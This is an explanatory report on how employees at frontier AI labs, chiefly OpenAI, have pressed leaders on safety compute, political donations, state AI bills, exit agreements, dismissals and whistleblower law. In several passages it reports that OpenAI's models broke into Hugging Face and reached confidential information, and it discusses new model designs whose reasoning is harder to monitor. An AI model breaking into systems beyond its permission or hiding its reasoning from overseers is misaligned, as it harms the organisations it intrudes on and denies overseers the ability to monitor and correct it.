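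OpenAI's promise of computing power did not help the Superalignment team much. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn spoke to about six anonymous people who knew the team's work, and they said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set each team's compute in a quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, then chief technology officer, was one of the decision-makers. OODA Loop carried a similar account from a member of the team, who may also have been one of Kahn's sources.

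The wording gave executives a lot of room, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was worth 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread it evenly over four years. If the company was using 400 units a year by the third year, the team's 5 units would be 1.25% of the total, and OpenAI would still be keeping the pledge.

No one told the team how the pledged compute would be spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the pledge could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The New Yorker later put the team's real share at 1% to 2%, according to a brief summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that second-hand figure is right, it fits the last of these schedules, and OpenAI could in theory have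 provided the rest by 2027. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

Chips were scarce, and other research teams probably also got fewer than they wanted. Without OpenAI's internal budgets, outsiders can't tell whether executives treated Superalignment worse than other teams. But OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured, and had made no such promise to the other teams. Superalignment did publish some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment.

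Five of Kahn's sources said that getting compute became harder after the fight over Altman's job, while another said it had been hard from the start. If the five are right, the staff's victory in November 2023 may have hurt the safety team. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute, never came back to work after Altman's return. His vote to dismiss Altman had probably already cost him much of that influence, but the staff letter put him on the losing side.

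Superalignment's requests passed the first three steps of the five-step chain and failed at the fourth. The team knew what it needed, asked for it repeatedly, and reached the executives who made the decision, but they refused. They did so despite a public promise, a famous co-founder at the head of the team, and a company announcement that had called the problem unsolved.

### Moving the people and the work

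After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was reassigning them. The company said it was redistributing their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), and Goldman (2024) relayed a report that it would fold the team into broader research efforts. Altman and Brockman defended their approach in a joint post. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and what they called harmony between safety and capabilities, with more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

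There is a decent case for spreading safety researchers across a company. A safety researcher who sits beside the engineers training the next model may notice a fault sooner, and the engineers may pick up some of her habits. But researchers who are spread out have no shared budget and no manager whose job is to argue for one. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left after working on the safety of very advanced AI, so some of the expertise was leaving the company instead of spreading through it.

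OpenAI's catastrophic-risk team, Preparedness, lost two leaders within a year, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* in the newsletter Obsolete. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. In April 2025 Candela announced that he had become "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare.

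A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and now spread preparedness work over several teams. The spokesperson said rotating the group's leaders would combine continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". About a year after Superalignment ended, OpenAI had therefore dispersed much of its other work on catastrophic risk. Some version of the preparedness team evidently survived, because there was a later dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026.

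None of this shows that OpenAI moves people in order to quiet them. Nothing in Obsolete's account suggests that Mądry or Candela had objected to anything, and Candela sounded delighted to be writing code again. Superalignment's leaders had objected, but they resigned before the company broke up their team. There is better evidence for concern about the fifth step, whether a change lasts. Even if a worried employee spends years persuading executives to create a safety team, a new executive can quickly dissolve it for reasons unrelated to her.

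### Brockman's second donation

The clearest concession came from OpenAI executive Greg Brockman, who backed out of a second personal donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million in 2025, and it said they would give the same amount in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

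In February 2026 some OpenAI staff thought Brockman's political donations excessive, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which summarised reporting by WIRED. He did not give way quickly, replying that OpenAI had never had universal consensus. That month Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that the company itself would not fund super PACs. He said OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*.

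In February, Leading the Future was still saying that the second gift would arrive by the end of March. It had not arrived by the end of June. On 1 June OpenAI published a post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* for Semafor that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had given employees a preview.

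Semafor obtained internal Slack messages from OpenAI. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of that reporting, describes anger among engineers and researchers, who warned that the donations were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. Ten days after the company's post, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he had "no plans to donate more at this time".

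This is better evidence of staff influence than Curi's article alone. Brockman listed his colleagues' distraction as a concern in his message, and the warning about Anthropic was a threat to leave, even if nobody named a date. He wrote in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain his decision. He also never announced the decision, though an executive who mainly wanted to please voters would have had good reason to. The public learned of it on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it.

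Brockman was also under other pressure. An online campaign was urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over his support for Donald Trump. He and his wife had given a separate $25 million to Trump's super PAC. The second gift to Leading the Future was already late when he wrote to staff, so he may have been wavering for other reasons. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favours tighter rules, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. That seems about right, though the group has an interest in claiming a victory.

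*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000. It describes the donors as researchers who study AI's risks, which makes them safety staff. The Slack complaints seem to have come from a broader group that included engineers, so this is one of the few cases where capabilities staff probably helped to change an executive's mind. They did not need to believe in an AI catastrophe to do so, because a worry about recruitment was enough.

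Brockman sent his message less than a year ago, and the words "at this time" leave him free to give again. The group still has his first $25 million, as well as $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress. Staff kept a large sum out of those campaigns, or at least delayed it, but did not stop the campaigns.

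### OpenAI's changed position on state bills

OpenAI also changed what it wanted from state legislatures. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected AI developers from liability for some extreme harms. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible", because it asked very little of a company in exchange for near-total protection. OpenAI said the bill reduced the risk of serious harm.

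It later backed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315, which is now law. Large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires one. The developers must also run an anonymous reporting process that gives employees monthly updates on their reports and sends quarterly summaries to officers and directors. If the process works, it will help at the third step of the chain, because a middle manager would find it harder to bury a report.

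In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180" from OpenAI's earlier opposition, but the change may have been smaller than that. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor warned about fragmented regulation without mentioning SB 53, and calls the new position a change of emphasis.

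On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. The other two cover children's use of chatbots and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI towards these positions. Her sources close to the companies said executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Lehane gave OpenAI's reason, writing that it had reconsidered some of the bills after "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance pointed to public opinion, telling Reuters that some leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

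The August request fits the company's explanation fairly well. OpenAI wanted the law to require monitoring for models that get past another organisation's security and reach its confidential information, as OpenAI's own models had just done at Hugging Face. An employee may have drafted the request, but OpenAI would have had to respond to the incident even if its staff had said nothing.

OpenAI's support for four California bills in September looks more like politics. All four had already passed the legislature, so its support could affect only whether the governor signed them. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) had reported three important hires for state policy, with ties to both parties, as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country. A company that expects regulation to pass despite its opposition has good reason to support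 it late and ask for better terms.

One critic of the researchers supports the staff's claim. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but may have found it easier to blame them than to admit that OpenAI's executives had changed their minds. These explanations can all be partly true, since a jump in capabilities alarms employees and voters as well as executives. Still, the evidence that staff changed OpenAI's position on the bills is weaker than the evidence that they stopped Brockman's gift, because no leaked message links a particular endorsement to a particular objection.

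### Objections to new model designs

Objections to OpenAI's technical plans seem to have had less effect. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment, raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new model architectures before the company fired them. These designs could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. The Journal reports no change of plan in response.

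After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that keeping models monitorable "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI". The company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' parting letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

This is close to a postponement, because OpenAI accepted the principle but set no public date and described a commitment that needs its rivals to join. The condition may be sincere, since a lab that alone refuses to build less readable models may fall behind if those models turn out to be much more capable. But the condition also lets OpenAI continue with its own designs until everyone agrees, which may never happen. It is too early to judge what came of the statement.

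### Why lobbying may be easier to change

In these cases, leaders changed their political positions more readily than their technical plans, probably mainly because the political changes required them to give up less. Dropping a donation saves money. Endorsing a bill is a bigger sacrifice, but the bill also binds competitors, so it puts OpenAI at little disadvantage. A lab that gives a safety team thousands of chips, or rejects a faster architecture, gives up something its rivals will keep.

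Secrecy also makes some decisions harder to oppose. Anyone at OpenAI could read about Brockman's donation in the newspaper, discuss it with colleagues, and criticise it online without revealing anything confidential. Staff who object to an unreleased architecture may not be allowed to describe it to people on the next team, let alone to a journalist. They therefore have fewer potential allies, and they could lose their jobs for going public.

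However, outsiders hear about endorsements because companies announce them. If an engineer persuaded a research leader to abandon a risky design, neither would have much reason to tell anyone. Staff may therefore have changed more training plans than the public evidence suggests. OpenAI did slow some of its training in August 2026, but it had just discovered what its models had done to Hugging Face, so it is hard to know how much anyone's objections contributed.

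### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other labs may not respond as OpenAI does. Curi reports that Google employees have also signed public letters at important moments between companies and the government, but she doesn't say what Google's leaders did about them. She describes no comparable dispute at Meta or xAI, but we can infer little about either company from that. Staff who never leak their messages may have leaders who listen, may be afraid of their leaders, or may have no objections.

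Staff may have less leverage at Google, Meta and xAI than they did at OpenAI in 2023. Google and Meta have huge businesses outside frontier AI, so a walkout by researchers would threaten a smaller part of the company. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at xAI also control their companies much more firmly than Altman controlled OpenAI then. But Google and Meta compete with OpenAI for the same scarce researchers, and the warning that good people would leave for a rival, which seems to have worked on Brockman, could work on their executives too.

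## Contracts, dismissals and legal protection for staff who object

An employee who objects at a frontier lab may lose her job, her shares, or the freedom to talk about what she saw. Fear of these losses matters most at the second step of the five-step chain, when she decides whether to tell anyone. A lab can discourage many employees from speaking up by punishing very few, because the others see what happens to those who do.

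### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Companies often offer severance money for such a promise, so an employee who refuses loses only that extra money. OpenAI instead made the promise a condition of keeping vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned by staying long enough.

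OpenAI's equity documents allowed it to cancel a departing employee's vested equity if she did not sign a general release, a contract giving up her legal claims against the company. The release also contained the lifelong promise and barred her from revealing that the promise existed, so current employees had little chance of learning about it before they resigned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox published the terms on 17 May, the week Sutskever and Leike resigned. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature,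 that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

Kokotajlo's refusal clearly helped change OpenAI's policy, though it took a journalist's reporting to make the policy embarrassing. He did not work on capabilities, but the agreements applied to everyone who left, so the change also freed former capabilities engineers to speak. OpenAI gave up little, since it said it had never used the power.

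The change did not protect unvested equity. If an engineer has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and the company dismisses her after one year, she keeps $1 million and loses $3 million.

OpenAI's contracts stayed under scrutiny that summer. Anonymous whistleblowers complained about the company to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Whistleblower Network News, five senators then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have kept staff from reporting risks to regulators.

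### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. The four who still worked there all signed anonymously, as did two who had left. Most of the named signers, including Kokotajlo, had worked on alignment or governance, so the letter came mainly from safety staff.

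The signers argued that companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in a passage that NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it protects people who report crimes and most of the risks they feared were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Do not use contracts to stop people from criticising the company over risks, or take away their vested equity for doing so.
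- Create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

No frontier lab publicly adopted all four. OpenAI had largely met the first before the letter appeared, and labs have since partly met the second. The fourth is much more demanding, because a company would have to accept that an employee may sometimes judge for herself when the internal channels have failed.

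The letter probably had more effect on legislators than on the labs. California's law and the main federal bill both cover some dangers that are not illegal, as the signers wanted. Sayidali and colleagues were still using the letter in August 2026 to argue for the federal bill. But legislators had other reasons to act, including Kokotajlo's story and the incidents of 2026.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

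OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team. Izmailov had left that team to work on reasoning, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which mentions no safety objection by him. OpenAI did not say publicly what either had allegedly leaked.

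Aschenbrenner gave his version on a podcast that June. He had written a memo saying that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and after a security incident he sent it to some board members. He said the company reprimanded him and later told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. He said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document about preparing for advanced AI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* repeats his claim that he shared it with three outside researchers. An OpenAI spokeswoman said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

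Both sides agree that he shared something with outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was confidential and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for it if he had never written to the board. Many researchers ask outsiders to comment on drafts, so a company that wants to remove someone may be able to find a breach. OpenAI could also have been enforcing a rule it cared about.

Company politics is another possible explanation. Silicon describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

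A more recent case is just as hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the remaining staff notice this.

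### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026, were also safety staff. The Wall Street Journal gives the best account of the preceding months. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for labs to avoid models that reason without writing their steps down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

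Meanwhile, Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

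On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny being the source.

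OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, according to their own accounts:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
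| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake, and reported it |

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he received nothing in writing.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," The Straits Times reported in *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

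The three published their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees the next day. They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, honour its pledge to host outside assessors, and let its researchers keep talking openly with the wider safety field. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", as Engadget reported, and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

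OpenAI replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the note, in which research leaders claimed to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but declined to describe it, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

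The public still does not know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, who received it, or whether any of it was secret. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it found The Information's source. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. She did not say what the other reasons were.

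### Retaliation, misconduct or a leak hunt

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thought the reported reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but one investigation can also find different violations by different people. All details of the reasons come from the researchers, who might not know everything OpenAI found or might leave out what hurts their case.

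OpenAI had tolerated a lot of open dissent, so holding alarming opinions was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed. Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The three say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a July petition for slower AI development. If that is right, fewer than 1% of the signers could have lost their jobs in these dismissals.

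Unlike most of the petitioners, the three had close contact with outside researchers and worked on a commercially sensitive subject, so leak investigators would naturally look at them first. Balesni said that part of him hoped the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. On the public evidence, a leak hunt by people who saw outside contact as disloyal is at least as plausible as a plan to silence critics. The leak-hunt explanation is also compatible with some real breach of the rules.

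Any of these explanations could affect colleagues in much the same way, because staff can't avoid a violation that nobody will describe. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz called clear rules of this kind an early test of whether OpenAI wants open discussion. He thought OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to follow them, so outsiders could learn little from its agreement.

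Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues now fear talking to third parties and raising safety concerns. He is well placed to hear this but has an obvious interest in the claim, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented on the dismissals. They may be afraid, or they may know something that makes the dismissals look reasonable but that they can't disclose.

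In a letter to Altman on 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter creates publicity but, unlike a subpoena, does not compel the company to reply.

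On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, so it did not use the dismissals to end such work altogether. But the terms limit how useful employees' testimony can be. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of the four, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Wang feared that employees would be too scared to tell the assessors anything.

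### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for staff who warn about catastrophic AI risks. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain warnings or using contracts to prevent such warnings. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

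The definition fits Korbak's job but probably leaves out most capabilities staff, so the law's special protection goes mainly to people the lab already employs to work on safety. An engineer who makes pretraining faster is not employed to assess or manage safety incidents. Someone who builds sandboxes for reinforcement learning has a stronger claim, because keeping models contained is part of her job, but a court might have to decide whether she is covered.

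Other engineers still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager with power to correct it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a pretraining engineer who sees her lab breaking its framework may be able to report that as a legal violation. She has no such protection if the lab follows a framework that she thinks is too weak.

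SB 53 protects warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's models would break into Hugging Face, but expected nothing worse, would have struggled to meet that test.

| Law | Status | Who it covers | What they can report |
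|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers |
| New York's general labour law | In force | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| EU whistleblower directive | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act |
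| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deals mainly with developers' safety plans and incident reports. The state's general labour law gives staff there most of their protection, whether or not they do safety work. It could help a capabilities engineer in New York more than SB 53 helps one in San Francisco, but most of the frontier labs' staff work in California.

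The European directive lets people report inside the company or to the authorities. It also protects those who go public in narrow cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so careless testing could be a reportable breach. An engineer in San Francisco could send a report to the European authorities, but she would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

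The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help capabilities staff most because its protections do not depend on an employee's job. Sayidali and colleagues praise its broader definition of danger and its ban on clauses that force disputes into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

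Congress could also weaken the state protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the proposal passed without strong whistleblower provisions, staff could have less protection than they do now.

The October dismissals show another gap. SB 53 protects warnings to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. METR and Redwood Research are none of these, so Korbak's messages to Greenblatt would probably get no protection, even if they concerned a real catastrophic risk. Balesni's talks with a senior executive about unreadable models would have a better chance of protection if he could persuade a court that he was warning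 of a catastrophic danger. Once an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 requires the developer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A lawsuit could also force OpenAI to describe the breach it has refused to discuss, much as Musk's lawsuit revealed the old board's reasons for dismissing Altman.

### The labs' own reporting policies

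OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy includes an anonymous hotline, a ban on retaliation, and an acknowledgement that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2024 version of that policy, it also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In July 2024, Anthropic had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained such clauses, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. Google and Meta have general codes of conduct and hotlines, which mainly concern misconduct and lawbreaking.

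Anthropic's promise about public speech is more useful to a former engineer who wants to speak out, while OpenAI's hotline covers a wider range of misconduct. Both work best for an employee who can point to a broken rule, and neither offers a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinion.

SB 53 now also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting process much like the one in Illinois's SB 315, including the quarterly summaries to directors. Anonymity is harder to protect in practice, because a complaint may concern a training run that only six people understood.

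### What still deters capabilities engineers

Protection from retaliation helps an employee speak, and a channel to the directors helps her concern reach someone who can decide. In the illustrative calculation, raising her chance of speaking from 0.5 to 0.8 raises her overall chance of success from 0.5% to 0.8%. If the quarterly summaries also doubled her chance of reaching a decision-maker, from 0.4 to 0.8, her overall chance would be 1.6%. When the chief executive alone decides on a release, that chance still cannot exceed 5%, because neither rule makes him more likely to agree.

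A case from OpenAI fits this pattern. According to Casar's letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the break-in at Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The letter does not mention any punishment of the two employees. They apparently got through the first three steps and failed at the fourth, where a law against retaliation could not have helped them.

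A law that lets staff go to a regulator could help at the fourth step, because the regulator might overrule the chief executive. But if an engineer in California takes the serious personal risk of reporting a danger when no rule has been broken, there may be no official with the power to stop the training run. The official she informs could mainly ask questions.

An employee who objects takes a large personal risk even where the law is on her side. A court may take years to decide whether her dismissal was illegal, but her equity stops vesting at once. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she generally has 60 days to find another employer or change her immigration status. Other labs might hire her within a week, or they might hesitate because they have read that she sued her last employer.

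The leak investigation probably also made it riskier to look for allies. Before objecting to a new architecture, an engineer would be sensible to ask an independent expert whether her fear is reasonable. After October 2026, an engineer at OpenAI might expect to be fired for messaging that expert privately, even if the message contained nothing secret.

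## Open letters signed by staff of several labs

An engineer can sign a public letter without revealing anything confidential, and her company will find it harder to punish her if hundreds of colleagues have signed too. Staff of rival labs can also sign the same letter, which is useful when each lab's leaders say they would be more careful if the others were. The best-known precedent is a 2018 protest inside a single company, Google.

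### Google and Project Maven

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned.

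In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons but allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. The 4,000 signers got most of what they asked for, even though they were less than 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Google's parent company.

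Google's withdrawal from Maven is stronger evidence of staff influence than most of the later cases. Google had wanted more military business, and no regulator was telling it to withdraw. The signers also asked for something Google could do alone and outsiders could check. But Maven was a tiny part of Google's revenue, so losing it mattered little compared with losing engineers.

After Google's concession, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the weapons pledge, Google removed it from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them with national security.

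Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, reviewed six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to bargaining power, which came from high demand for scarce skills. Google's engineers had both in 2018. Frontier researchers have even more bargaining power, but they disagree far more about AI risk than Google's protesters did about Maven.

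*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, looks at a decade of protests. It divides the reporting of a harm into three steps: someone identifies it, someone with authority decides whether it counts as a harm, and the organisation responds. Workers claim a say in the second step because the system affects them, because they built it, or because they know how it works. The Maven protesters relied mainly on having built the system. A frontier engineer who warns of catastrophe relies more on what she knows, and a chief scientist can answer that he knows at least as much.

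### We Will Not Be Divided

In late February 2026, while Anthropic was refusing some of the Pentagon's terms for using its models, Google and OpenAI employees published a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. The Pentagon was also negotiating with their companies, and the signers thought it was trying to make each lab fear that the others would give in. They asked their leaders to jointly refuse to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds of people at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed within days.

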